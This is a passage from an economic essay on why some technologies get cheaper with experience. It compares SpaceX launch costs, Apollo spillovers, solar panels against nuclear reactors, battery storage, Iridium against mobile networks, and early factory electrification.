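Around 1995, sending a kilogram to low Earth orbit cost about $10,200 on Ariane 5, the European rocket that led the market before Falcon 9. By about 2020, the price on Falcon 9 was $2,600. This comparison favors SpaceX a bit, because Ariane 5 was designed mainly to carry satellites to much higher orbits, and the Falcon 9 figure assumes the maximum payload, which the rocket can lift only if it saves no fuel for landing. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) uses $3,600 for the reusable version, still about a third of the Ariane price.

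These figures are prices, and SpaceX does not disclose its launch costs. Outside estimates run from about $15 million to $28 million per launch, against list prices of $67 million to $74 million. If these estimates are right, outside customers pay between two and five times the cost.

*Prices and Competition in Vertically Integrated Launch Markets* (2026) finds that advertised Falcon 9 prices, adjusted for inflation, have not fallen nearly as far as the learning curve would suggest. It attributes this to SpaceX's ownership of Starlink, a satellite internet service that can use the same rockets. Suppose a launch costs $20 million and a load of Starlink satellites would bring in $70 million more than the satellites cost. Selling that launch to another customer means giving up $50 million in profit, so SpaceX won't accept less than $70 million. If the launch cost drops to $10 million, the forgone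 profit rises to $60 million and the minimum price is still $70 million. Rivals can then charge more too. The argument holds only while SpaceX has fewer rockets than it could use.

Some estimates of the learning rate for launch are very high. Live in the Future's *Space Launch Costs Are Falling Faster Than Steamships or Solar* calculates a rate of 30% from data collected by Alessio Terzi at Cambridge, in which the cost per kilogram falls from $87,023 in 1960 to $3,841 in 2024. But the calculation uses only those two points and assumes about ten launches by 1960. Assuming 40 would raise the rate to more than 37%. Terzi's data also show costs rising in the Shuttle era and falling much faster after about 2010, which looks more like decades of little progress followed by a better design than like steady learning from experience.

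### Starlink and Starship

SpaceX launched 31 Falcon 9s in 2021 and 170 rockets in 2025, 122 of them for Starlink, according to Live in the Future. The company's *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, reports that SpaceX has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023, and that its Falcon rockets have a success rate above 99%. The Falcon 9 therefore flies several times as often as NASA once hoped the Shuttle would, but mostly to launch SpaceX's own satellites.

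SpaceX answered The Space Review's second objection, the lack of a big market for cheap launch, by creating that market with Starlink. The network had 1.5 million subscribers in March 2023, 10.3 million three years later, and 13.6 million at the end of September 2026 (Keith, *Starlink Reaches 13.6 Million Subscribers Globally as SpaceX Revenue Jumps 161%*, 2026). Cheap launches made the network affordable, and the network supplied enough flights to spread the fixed costs. But sales per subscriber have been falling (BNN Bloomberg, *SpaceX quarterly revenue surges in debut results but sales per subscriber fall*, 2026), so the newer customers are probably worth less than the early ones.

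SpaceX's next rocket, Starship, is designed to reuse both stages. It first reached orbit on September 28, 2026. On its next flight, in November, it released 26 of the new V3 Starlink satellites and spent most of a day in orbit before the launch tower's mechanical arms caught the upper stage (Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026)). SpaceX had meant to catch the booster too, but diverted it into the Gulf of Mexico. SpaceX had caught three boosters of an earlier version and reflown two, but had not yet recovered one of the current version.

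Each load of V3 satellites adds as much capacity as ten Falcon 9 launches, according to *SpaceX launches Starship on 22-hour Flight 15 test*. In November, Falcon 9 launched no Starlink satellites for the first time in four years (Wall 2026, *A vision of the future*). If Starship takes over that work permanently, SpaceX will have spare Falcon 9s, and outside customers might finally see lower prices.

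Catching Starship's upper stage doesn't show that reusing it will be cheap, because the cost will depend more on how much work the stage needs between flights. Unlike a Falcon 9 booster, it returns at orbital speed behind heat-resistant tiles, as the Shuttle did. By mid-November, no Starship upper stage had flown twice.

Starship also needs a lot of flights. *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023) finds the often-quoted goal of $30 per kilogram feasible in 30 years if Starship is by then flying about eight times a day with 150 tons on board. That would be around 440,000 tons a year, roughly 200 times what SpaceX launched in 2025. New Space Economy points out that Elon Musk's figures for Starship refer to SpaceX's own costs, and customers may pay much more.

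### Beyond the space industry

Launch is only one of the costs of doing anything in space. Cornet and colleagues collected several others:

| | About 1995 | About 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to low Earth orbit, per kilogram | $10,200 | $2,600 |
| Satellite hardware, per kilogram | $55,000 | under $7,000 |
| Satellite communications capacity, per megabit per second per month | $1,000 | $10 |

Building and launching a kilogram of satellite cost about $65,000 in 1995 and less than $10,000 in 2020. Most of the saving came from the satellite, much of it from smaller and cheaper electronics, many of them developed for smartphones. Free launch would have reduced the 1995 total by only 16%. Cheaper rockets alone would not have produced Starlink, though these figures somewhat understate their contribution, because cheap launch also lets satellite makers worry less about weight and replace their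 satellites more often.

The effect on the wider economy is still small. SpaceX's prospectus cites an estimate of $613 billion for the global space economy in 2024, a little over half a percent of world output. Most of the sector's revenue comes from older services such as navigation and satellite television, which made up 87% of it in 2019. GPS, probably the most useful thing anyone has put into orbit, went up on expensive rockets. Starlink has less than 1% of the world's fixed broadband subscriptions. It matters a great deal to people on ships or remote farms, but most people in cities already have something cheaper. Even at SpaceX, the AI business, which rents out computing power from data centers on the ground, brought in more revenue than Starlink in the third quarter of 2026 (Boucher (2026), in *SpaceX Q3 2026*).

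A general-purpose technology would prompt inventions in other industries, and for cheap launch the best-funded candidate is the orbital data center, which would run on constant sunlight. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* calculates that launching enough satellite to supply one kilowatt costs $14,700 per year of use at a launch price of $3,600 per kilogram, and $810 at $200 per kilogram. On the ground, a kilowatt for a year costs about $700 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Orbital data centers therefore look hopeless at current launch prices and roughly competitive at $200 per kilogram, before counting the cost of the satellites or of repairs, which would be difficult in orbit. SpaceX expects to start launching such satellites as early as 2028. Cheap launch has transformed the space industry, and whether it transforms other industries depends largely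 on whether a use like this one succeeds.

### Did Apollo pay for itself?

Apollo's defenders say it changed the economy through spillovers, the benefits other industries got from what its engineers learned. Their best example is probably computer chips. In the early 1960s Apollo's guidance computer used a large share of all the integrated circuits made in the United States, so NASA paid for some of the early growth in production of a technology that later became very cheap. But the Air Force was soon buying chips in bulk for its Minuteman missiles, so the industry might have grown nearly as fast without Apollo.

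In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) estimated how the space race affected American manufacturing. They used the rivalry with the Soviet Union to identify places and industries that received research money because of the space race, and found that output, employment and investment rose in space-related industries. But the gains were about as large as those economists find from other government spending, including spending unrelated to research. This method could miss benefits that reached the whole country at once, as cheaper chips did.

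Research spending in general seems to do better than that. *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending* (Antolin-Diaz and Surico, 2025) finds that public research and development raises productivity and output over the long run, while government consumption has a modest effect at most. This is good evidence for funding research, but it isn't specific to Apollo, and only part of Apollo's budget paid for research that others could use.

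Cornet and colleagues object that the spillovers had an enormous opportunity cost, because the same money and engineers could have produced other things. NASA sent only one scientist to the Moon, on the last mission, which it would hardly have done if the aim had been science. I find the opportunity cost objection convincing up to a point, but it assumes that the money would otherwise have gone to something useful.

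Apollo was probably a poor investment compared with spending the same $25.8 billion on well-chosen research. But Congress funded it to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon and might not have spent anything like that sum on ordinary research, so Apollo may have been a reasonable investment compared with what Congress would otherwise have done.

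## Nuclear reactors and solar panels

Governments also paid for the early development of nuclear reactors and solar panels. American engineers first developed power reactors for submarines in the 1950s, and satellites were among the first uses of solar cells. Both technologies had more room to get cheaper than Concorde. Sunlight is free and uranium is only a small part of the cost of nuclear power, so the price of the electricity depended mostly on the cost of building the equipment. Solar panels are now more than a thousand times cheaper than in 1976, but reactors in the United States became about ten times more expensive to build between the 1960s and the 2000s.

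### Solar panels and Wright's law

In 1976 a solar module, the finished panel that goes on a roof or in a field, cost $106.09 per watt in 2019 dollars, and the world had installed only 0.3 megawatts. By 2019 the price had fallen to $0.38 and the total had reached 578,553 megawatts, according to Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity*. Those two points are enough for a rough estimate of the learning rate:

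number of doublings = log₂(578,553 / 0.3) ≈ 20.9

remaining share of the price = 0.38 / 106.09 ≈ 0.0036

learning rate = 1 − 0.0036^(1/20.9) ≈ 24%

Over so many doublings, small differences in the rate have a large effect on the price. Earlier studies found an average rate of about 20%, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). At that rate, the 2019 price would have been about $1.00.

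By the end of 2025 the world had installed about 2,844 gigawatts, another 2.3 doublings, so the formula predicts a price of about $0.20. The actual price was $0.09, less than half of that even before allowing for inflation, according to the *International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics* (ITRPV, 2026), an annual industry report. The ITRPV estimates a learning rate of 26% for 1976 to 2025, and *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) gives 26.7%.

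Some of the recent drop in panel prices probably won't last. Factories could make about 1,460 gigawatts of modules a year by the end of 2025 but shipped only 706, and IEA PVPS's *Trends 2025* (2025) describes prices so low that they threatened manufacturers everywhere. Panels may therefore be selling for less than they cost to make. Temporary price swings also inflate ITRPV's learning rate of 40.8% since 2006, because a silicon shortage had raised prices at the start of that period and a glut lowered them at the end.

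A return to the trend would hardly hurt buyers, because panels are now a small part of a solar farm's cost. A large solar farm in Europe or Asia costs $0.50 to $0.56 per watt, and panels account for only about 17% of that. In the United States, where panels and most other parts cost more, the total is $0.90 to $1.10 per watt.

The rest of the solar farm has become cheaper too. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that since 1990, the cost of panels and of everything else, including frames, wiring, installation and permits, has fallen by about 12% a year. The non-turbine costs of wind farms have not fallen in the same way. They suggest this is because turbines kept getting bigger and harder to install, while panels stayed about the same size and installers could repeat the same job. More efficient panels probably helped as well, because they provide more watts for the same frame and the same hour of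 work.

Subsidies paid for many of the doublings. Germany and Spain guaranteed high prices for solar electricity when it was still among the most expensive kinds, which gave manufacturers a reason to expand.

Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar electricity has become about 10,000 times cheaper since 1957, with a thousandfold decline by 2005, before Chinese panels reached world markets. They attribute 0.05% of the total cost decline to China, although many people give it most of the credit. By their measure, nearly all of the decline happened when solar was far too expensive for ordinary use. If every halving of the price counts equally, the roughly fivefold reduction they attribute to China is about 17% of the total. That reduction also made solar competitive with coal and gas.

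### Reactor costs in four countries

Most studies of reactors compare overnight costs, which exclude interest, as if the reactor were built in one night. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that these costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France between the 1960s and the 2000s. In China they had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since.

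*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) estimates a learning rate of −115% for 107 American plants, meaning that costs more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity. Because this average could hide progress on individual designs, the paper also examines the four standard designs that utilities had built most often. Costs rose for all four. The first plant was the cheapest of its design in three cases and among the cheapest in the fourth.

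Reactor costs had started rising before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a partial meltdown in Pennsylvania that led to stricter rules and that many people blame for the increase. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, finds that costs stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s. Among the 48 American reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident, the cost rose from $600–900 per kilowatt to about $1,800–2,500.

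French reactors from after 1990 cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as those from 1974, according to *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010), which worked out the costs from little-known public records. Grubler called this increase "negative learning". It happened even though France seemed to have everything it needed to learn from building reactors, with centralized decisions, standard designs, stable regulation and quick construction.

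Using construction costs published by the French national auditor in 2012, Rangel and Lévêque (2015) found in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* that earlier studies had overestimated the cost increase. Larger reactors had still cost more, but among reactors of the same size and type, costs fell with experience. France lost part of those savings when it moved to larger models.

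*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) makes the widest comparison, with costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. It criticizes previous studies for covering only two countries and 26% of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010. Costs rose much more slowly in several of the other countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell. The paper concludes that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to get more expensive.

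Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, accused Lovering et al. of cherry-picking data and of including misleading figures for early demonstration reactors. Including these experimental plants can make the industry's first years look like a period of rapid learning. The same objection may apply to the early decline that Lang reports. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Lovering and Nordhaus worked for the Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, and their paper had criticized earlier studies by the researchers who replied.

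The reply's other objection was that overnight costs leave out interest. Suppose a reactor has an overnight cost of $5 billion, the builder spends it evenly and all the money is borrowed:

| Build time | Interest rate | Cost at completion |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 years | 2% | $5.3 billion |
| 5.5 years | 7% | $6.1 billion |
| 11 years | 7% | $7.4 billion |

The slow, expensive loan adds 48% to the cost, even though the workers and materials cost the same. Overnight costs, which exclude interest, are a fair measure of how well people build, but a customer has to pay the interest too. Delays usually increase wage costs as well as interest. The expansion of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which added the only two American reactors begun and finished this century, was supposed to cost $14 billion. It took 11 years and cost $35 billion, according to *How China overtook the US in nuclear vitality*.

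Chinese builders usually finish a reactor in five to six years. China's state-owned companies also borrow cheaply and sell power under long-term contracts, as Nye describes in *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*. A comparison of overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction, therefore understates China's advantage, although some of that advantage is a subsidy.

Liu and colleagues attribute most of China's cost reduction to replacing imports. China first bought foreign reactors and made the simple parts itself, then moved on to making reactor cores and other critical components. Some Chinese parts cost half as much as imported ones. South Korea took a similar route. But a country can replace its imports only once, and China's costs have been flat since, a learning rate of about zero. I still count flat costs as a success, because China added safety features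 after the 2011 Fukushima accident and many other countries' costs rose over the same years. These figures deserve some caution because, as Eash-Gates and colleagues note, China, Japan and South Korea have published little cost data that outsiders have verified.

### Why the formula fails for reactors

In Wright's formula, the American reactors' learning rate of −115% gives b ≈ −1.10, so the cost of a reactor rises slightly faster than the total built. Three doublings of that total multiply the cost by about ten. At the 6% saving per doubling assumed in the industry's own guidelines, they would have cut the cost by 17%.

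The formula treats b as a constant for each technology. If b were constant, American, French and Chinese reactors should have followed similar paths, since most of them work on the same principle. It also seems unlikely that building reactors made Americans worse at building them. Regulations, designs and the workforce were all changing at the same time, and the formula attributes their effects to experience.

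It also assumes that people keep making the same product. Two American plants with the same reactor model could have different owners, builders and sites, and fall under different versions of the safety rules, so experience from one plant might not help much at the next.

A reactor program also goes through few doublings of cumulative production. The 107 American plants, counted as one unit each, amount to fewer than seven doublings. If each doubling had cut costs by 20%, the last plant would have cost 22% as much as the first. That would have been an excellent result, but solar panels had gone through three times as many doublings by 2019.

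### Factories and building sites

The solar industry shipped around 1.5 billion panels in 2025, based on ITRPV's average of about 462 watts per new panel. The world has only ever built several hundred power reactors. *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonisation* (Wilson, 2023) calls products like panels granular and products like reactors lumpy, and argues that granular ones improve faster with experience and carry less risk. A factory that makes a bad batch of panels loses a day's work, but a utility that makes a mistake on a reactor can lose billions. This happened in South Carolina, where the owners of the VC Summer project abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

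Panels also have the advantage of being simple and standardized, while *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) classes reactors as complex and customized. In an interview with Roberts, in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt suggested judging a design's complexity by asking what else has to change if an engineer upgrades one part. A phone can take a bigger battery of the same voltage without other changes, but a wind turbine with longer blades may fall apart if nothing else is changed.

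Solar panels are simple to design but take hundreds of steps to make, a combination Schmidt considers ideal. A factory can improve each step and test the change on the next batch. For example, manufacturers learned to slice silicon thinner and waste less of it. A team building a reactor may break up before the next chance to try a change.

American cost records show how much went wrong on site. Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of one Westinghouse design into 61 categories and compared 1976 with 1987. The cost rose although the reactor had stayed the same, and 72% of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. Interviews with workers suggested they were unproductive for three-quarters of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials or crews were in each other's way. At the two most recent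 American projects, workers placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed.

Later design changes added to the cost. A newer Westinghouse reactor, the AP1000, can cool itself in an emergency without pumps because air flows naturally between a steel vessel and the concrete around it. With this gap, the steel and concrete no longer supported each other, so the steel had to be five times as thick as in 1987. The thicker steel was the biggest reason that the containment building, which keeps radioactive material inside after an accident, became so much more expensive.

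Westinghouse also tried to move some work into factories by using prefabricated steel modules. But workers still had to weld the modules together on site, run pipes and cables through them and carry out extra quality checks, and average productivity did not improve. Factory production seems to help only if it removes most of the work on site.

Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the increase in containment costs between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and procedures interfering directly with construction. I think regulation's share was at least that large, because some of the design changes were also for safety, and constant changes to the rules led to rework and low morale. But the direct costs of containment buildings are only 3% to 4% of a plant's cost, so the figure may not apply to the rest of the plant. Looser rules also wouldn't have fixed missing tools and badly scheduled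 crews, which are mostly management problems.

Small modular reactors are an attempt to make nuclear power more like solar. Replacing each 1,200-megawatt reactor with four of 300 megawatts adds two doublings to the number of reactors built. Published forecasts of the learning rate go up to about 10%, and at that rate two doublings would cut the cost per kilowatt by 19%. The small reactors would then end up cheaper only if the first one cost less than about 23% more per kilowatt than the first large one. At a 20% learning rate, they could start out 56% more expensive and still match the large reactors' cost, but no large reactor program has come close to that rate.

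### Nuclear power spread anyway

France went on to get about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors, even though they became more expensive to build. The early reactors were cheap enough, the government was determined to have them, and Grubler found that operating costs stayed flat. A technology can be widely adopted without getting cheaper if its first versions are affordable and a patient buyer orders many of them.

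The French nuclear program depended on a government that could commit to dozens of reactors, and rising costs made each further order harder to justify. Solar also had plenty of government help, but its costs fell until companies and households would buy panels with less of that help. IEA PVPS expected the panels already installed to supply at least 10% of the world's electricity in 2025.

### Nights and winters

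Solar electricity from large plants costs about 4 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, by Philipps and Warmuth's estimate. This is the levelized cost, which spreads the cost of building and running a plant over all the electricity it produces. A kilowatt-hour at noon in June counts the same as one on a January evening, although the second is usually worth much more. IIASA (2020), an Austrian research institute that took part in the work on granular technologies, points out that small devices such as solar panels still need electricity networks. The price of a panel doesn't include the cost of those networks.

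The solar farms in a region produce most of their power in the same few hours, so each new one lowers the price the others get. PCIM's *Solar power on the rise across Europe* reports that Europe now has many hours of negative wholesale electricity prices. Building more panels cannot solve this, however cheap they are.

Batteries can solve part of it. Their cost fell by 20% in 2024 and another 45% in 2025, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). The world installed enough batteries in 2025 to move 14% of that year's new solar generation to other times of day, and Chile and Australia installed enough to move more than half of theirs.

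A battery pack for the grid cost about $70 per kilowatt-hour of capacity in 2025, as PV Tech reports. The cost of storing electricity depends on how often the owner uses the battery. Suppose it lasts 15 years, ignoring interest, energy losses and all the other equipment:

| How often the battery is used | Pack cost per kilowatt-hour stored |
|---|---|
| Every night | 1.3 cents |
| Once a week | 9 cents |
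| Once a year | $4.67 |

Moving solar power from noon to the evening is therefore already cheap. Moving it from summer to winter in the same batteries would cost hundreds of times more, because they would be used far less often. Gombar, who writes for the research company BloombergNEF, warns that batteries also become less profitable as more are installed, since each gets less use.

Battery storage adds about 2 to 3 euro cents per kilowatt-hour with all costs included, according to the German broadcaster DW. Solar power in Germany costs 4 to 5 cents, so solar with storage would cost 6 to 8 cents, compared with an estimated 14 to 49 cents for nuclear power. The combination is even cheaper in sunny countries. But the solar figure only includes enough storage to last the night, while nuclear power is also available through a dark week in winter. Chinese reactors would also presumably cost much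 less than the German estimate.

Reactors have a milder version of the same problem. French demand falls at night and in summer, so some reactors have to reduce their output. Nearly all of a reactor's costs are fixed, so running it for half the year nearly doubles the cost of each kilowatt-hour. Using reactors only in the weeks when solar falls short would be very expensive. Gas plants suit those weeks better because they are cheap to build and burn fuel only when they run, though they emit carbon dioxide. Wind, hydropower and imports can also cover some of the gap, depending on the country.

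## Satellite phones and mobile phones

Iridium, a satellite phone company that the electronics maker Motorola set up, could not earn money from its network until it was finished, much like the owner of a nuclear reactor. It spent about $5 billion on satellites and went bankrupt nine months after it opened for business. Mobile phone companies built radio masts a few at a time and charged for calls from the start, much as a solar farm can sell electricity from its first panels while workers install the rest. They now have more than eight billion subscriptions.

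### How Iridium carried a call

In the late 1980s mobile phones worked only near masts, which companies had built in only a few large cities. *The Rise and Fall of Iridium* (MacCormack and Herman, 2000), a Harvard Business School case study, describes how three Motorola engineers proposed using satellites in place of masts. Most communications satellites sat 22,300 miles above the equator, where a satellite circles as fast as the Earth turns and so stays over one spot. Three to five such satellites can cover nearly the whole world, but they are too far away for the weak signal of a handheld phone. Iridium's satellites flew much lower, at about 485 miles.

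A call went from the phone to whichever satellite was overhead. Each satellite covered a circle about 2,700 miles across, and as it moved on, the network handed the call to the next one. Radio links between neighboring satellites let them pass a call around the world until it reached the other phone or a gateway, a ground station connected to the ordinary phone network. Globalstar, a rival, had no such links, so its satellites could connect a call only when they were also in range of a ground station. This left gaps over the oceans and poles.

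Iridium's engineers wanted a single gateway. But many governments owned their national phone companies and would have lost income from international calls, so Iridium sold regional investors the right to run their own gateways. It ended up with 12 gateways and a board of 28 directors from 17 countries.

### Why it needed nearly every satellite

Motorola's *Iridium System Application* (1990), its request for an American license, explains how the engineers chose the number of satellites. Every point on Earth had to have at least one satellite in view at all times. That took 77 satellites in the first design and 66 in the final design, which had six rings of eleven that passed over the poles.

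Iridium couldn't start with New York and add other cities later, because a satellite above New York would be nearly 3,000 miles away within ten minutes. Given the size of each satellite's coverage area, a complete ring of eleven satellites would have given a customer on the equator only about three hours of continuous service a day, split into two periods. Few people would buy a phone that worked on that schedule. Motorola told the regulator that it didn't expect revenue from calls to pay for any of the construction or launches.

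Iridium's engineering went well. Building a satellite usually took 18 to 36 months, but Motorola set up an assembly line that finished one every four and a half days. Iridium launched its satellites in about a year, starting in May 1997, and opened for calls on November 1, 1998.

### Forecasts and customers

In 1990 Motorola expected Iridium handsets to cost about $2,000, but they went on sale at about $3,000. According to NYU Stern's *Iridium* (2002), service was forecast to cost $50 a month plus $3 a minute, but in 1998 an American customer paid $70 a month plus $4 to $8 a minute for worldwide service. The average American mobile phone bill that year was $39 a month, enough for five to ten minutes on Iridium, excluding the monthly fee.

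| | Subscribers |
|---|---|
| Motorola's 1990 forecast for 2001 | 6 million |
| Iridium's 1991 forecast for its first year | 1.4 million |
| Iridium's target for the end of 1999 | 600,000 |
| Minimum in its bank loan terms, March 31, 1999 | 27,000 |
| Actual, end of 1998 | 3,000 |
| Actual, March 31, 1999 | 10,294 |
| Actual, at bankruptcy in August 1999 | 15,000 to 20,000 |
| Actual, end of 1999 | 55,000 |

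(The March count is from Via Satellite (1999), and the August range from The Independent and SpaceDaily (1999).)

Motorola had estimated six million subscribers by listing groups of possible users and guessing what share of each would sign up. Its guesses included 70% of the 300,000 large pleasure boats in the United States and 5% of the 8 million recreational vehicles. It expected more than half of the six million to use only paging, messaging and location services, not voice calls. Later evidence of demand was not much more reliable. Iridium's advertising in the summer of 1998 brought in 400,000 inquiries and 40,000 "intentions to purchase", but only 3,000 people had subscribed by the end of the year.

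Iridium's *Form 10-K Annual Report* for 1998 blames a shortage of phones and poorly trained sales staff. The company also had trouble selling to multinational firms, because each gateway owner had exclusive rights to its territory. These problems were real, but the same report says Motorola had made about 40,700 phones by March 1, 1999, roughly four times the number of subscribers at the end of that month. Price seems to have mattered more. In June Iridium cut the price of the handset to $1,000 and of international calls to $3 a minute. By December, despite being bankrupt, it had at least two and a half times as many subscribers as in August, though still far fewer than 600,000.

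Canceling the debt would not have saved the company. In January 2000 it took in $1.5 million, or about $28 per subscriber. Its contract with Motorola to operate and maintain the satellites cost $25 million that month, or about $460 per subscriber.

### One city at a time

A mobile phone company could put up masts in one city and start selling calls. Once it had enough customers, it could extend coverage along the main roads and into the next city. Where the network got crowded, it could add masts that each covered a smaller area, because masts far enough apart can use the same radio frequencies. Most of Iridium's satellites were over oceans at any given moment, and the company couldn't move their capacity to where it had the most customers.

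Handsets became much cheaper. Motorola's first handheld mobile phone cost $3,995 in 1984, but by the late 1990s many mobile companies were giving phones away to customers who signed a contract. Common standards helped lower the price. European companies agreed on one called GSM, and the first network to use it opened in Finland in 1991. A manufacturer could then sell the same phone in dozens of countries, which meant larger production runs and more doublings of cumulative production. Customers could also take their phones abroad, so business travelers, one of Iridium's main markets, had less need for a satellite phone.

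International Telecommunication Union figures in MacCormack and Herman's study show how fast mobile phones spread while Iridium was under construction:

| | 1990 | 1995 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile subscribers, millions | 11 | 91 | 319 | 472 |
| Mobile service revenue, billions | $11 | $75 | $154 | $192 |

Mobile companies took in about $590 billion between 1990 and 1998. Iridium took in $186,000.

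Some of the fastest growth came in countries with few landlines. Motorola had proposed satellite phone booths for rural India, where more than 500 million people had no telephone. India never had more than about 50 million landlines, but it passed a billion mobile subscriptions in 2015. Nigeria had around half a million landlines in 2000, for more than 120 million people, and over 80 million mobile subscriptions ten years later. One mast could serve a whole district without a wire to each house. Prepaid credit also let people buy a few minutes at a time, which suited customers who had no bank account or steady income. (Subscriptions overstate the number of users, since many people have more than one.)

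Mobile phones transformed economies partly because other industries built on them. In Kenya, for instance, people who had never had a bank account began sending money by text message.

### Small steps and a moving competitor

Mobile networks have cost far more in total than Iridium's $5 billion, but they succeeded partly because companies could test demand before spending most of the money. Suppose a company builds 20 masts for $10 million. If nobody subscribes, it has lost $10 million and can stop. If people do subscribe, their bills help pay for the next 20 masts, and a bank can look at actual accounts before lending more. Iridium's investors had to commit nearly all of the money based on a forecast.

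Satellite companies can copy part of this approach. Chaize (2003), in an MIT thesis, studied launching a small constellation first and enlarging it only if customers appear. Anderson, Cardin and Grogan (2022), in *Design and analysis of flexible multi-layer staged deployment for satellite mega-constellations*, calculate that their version would cut the expected lifetime cost by 22.9% compared with launching everything at once. But the first stage still has to cover the whole service area, so even the smallest useful constellation is expensive for a company that promises continuous coverage everywhere.

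Mobile companies sometimes made large bets too. In 2000 they paid more than £22 billion for third-generation licenses in Britain alone, before they had sold any of the new services. Many regretted it, but revenue from their millions of existing customers helped absorb the loss.

Iridium's other problem was that mobile networks kept improving while it was being built. Motorola said in 1990 that Iridium was not meant to compete with mobile networks and would serve the places they didn't reach. Its market therefore shrank every time a company put up a mast in a new area. If mobile networks reach 20% of the remaining potential customers each year, a satellite company that takes two years to build still has 64% of its market when it opens, while one that takes seven years has only 21%. Motorola had to settle parts of the satellite design in 1991, when there were 16 million mobile subscribers in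 the world. When Iridium opened in 1998, there were about 20 times as many.

Iridium's managers noticed the growth of mobile networks and redesigned their phone to use them as well. The chief executive, Edward Staiano, admitted in 1997 that they had "underestimated the growth of cellular". But the company was already launching its satellites, and a better phone couldn't restore the market it had planned for.

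I think competition from improving mobile phones hurt Iridium more than building its whole system at once. Building in stages would have saved its investors a lot of money, but it would not have attracted many more customers. Globalstar had a cheaper system with 48 satellites and planned to charge much less per minute, but it still filed for bankruptcy in 2002. ICO, which planned only about ten satellites in higher orbits, filed two weeks after Iridium, before it had started service.

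### The business that survived

In late 2000 a group of investors led by Dan Colussy, a former airline executive, bought the whole system for $25 million, about half a percent of what it had cost. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Iridium* quotes Colussy saying that Motorola had already uploaded the software to bring the satellites down. The US government helped by agreeing to buy $72 million of service over two years, according to the National Science Foundation. That was only $3 million a month, so the new owners also had to run the satellites for far less than the old Motorola contract had cost.

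Iridium gave up on ordinary consumers, and SatNews' *An Iridium Story of Never Say Die* (2009) describes its turn to industrial customers. Ships, aircraft, oil companies and soldiers will pay well for a connection in places where nobody will build a mobile phone mast. In 2025, Iridium had revenue of $872 million and an operating profit of $236 million.

This resembles British Airways' profit on Concorde, which also depended on somebody else having paid for the equipment. But Iridium replaced its satellites between 2017 and 2019 for about $3 billion, which it had to finance itself. Its niche can therefore support a satellite network, although the niche took almost two decades to grow large enough.

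### Satellite links to ordinary phones

Satellites can now connect to ordinary phones. New iPhones have been able to send emergency messages through Globalstar's satellites since 2022. In July 2025 the American carrier T-Mobile began selling a text service that uses SpaceX's Starlink satellites when a phone has no other signal.

Cheaper launches helped mainly by letting companies afford to put heavier satellites, or more of them, in orbit. An ordinary phone lacks the large antenna of an Iridium handset, so the satellite has to make up for it with a bigger antenna, which usually makes it heavier, or a lower orbit, which requires more satellites. The savings on a system like the original Iridium would have been smaller, because launches and insurance made up only about 18% of the planned cost before depreciation in Motorola's 1990 budget.

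SpaceX could also add the service in steps. It was already launching satellites for its broadband customers, and it equipped some of those satellites to reach phones. Text messages made a good first product because they can be delayed a few minutes until the next satellite passes, so T-Mobile could start charging before SpaceX had continuous coverage. Customers didn't have to buy a $3,000 handset, either.

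Demand for satellite service on ordinary phones is still hard to predict. TMF Associates, a satellite consultancy, calls many forecasts for this market "ludicrous". EchoStar, an American satellite company, planned to spend about $5 billion on a constellation for phones, but in September 2025 it agreed to sell much of its radio spectrum to SpaceX for about $17 billion. The growth of mobile networks now gives satellite companies billions of potential customers who already own a suitable phone. But most of those people are within reach of a mast nearly all the time, and may not pay much for coverage when they aren't.

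## Electric motors in factories

A mobile phone company could earn money from its first few masts. Factory owners could also start small with electricity, by buying a single motor, but most of the benefit came only after they redesigned the factory. Thomas Edison began selling electricity from central generating stations in New York and London in 1882, and within about a year electric motors were driving factory machinery, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Productivity in American factories didn't take off until the 1920s, as figures from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982) show:

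| Year | Electric share of power capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 47% in the thirty years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. Output per unit of capital rose by half after falling for decades.

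### From one engine to a motor on every machine

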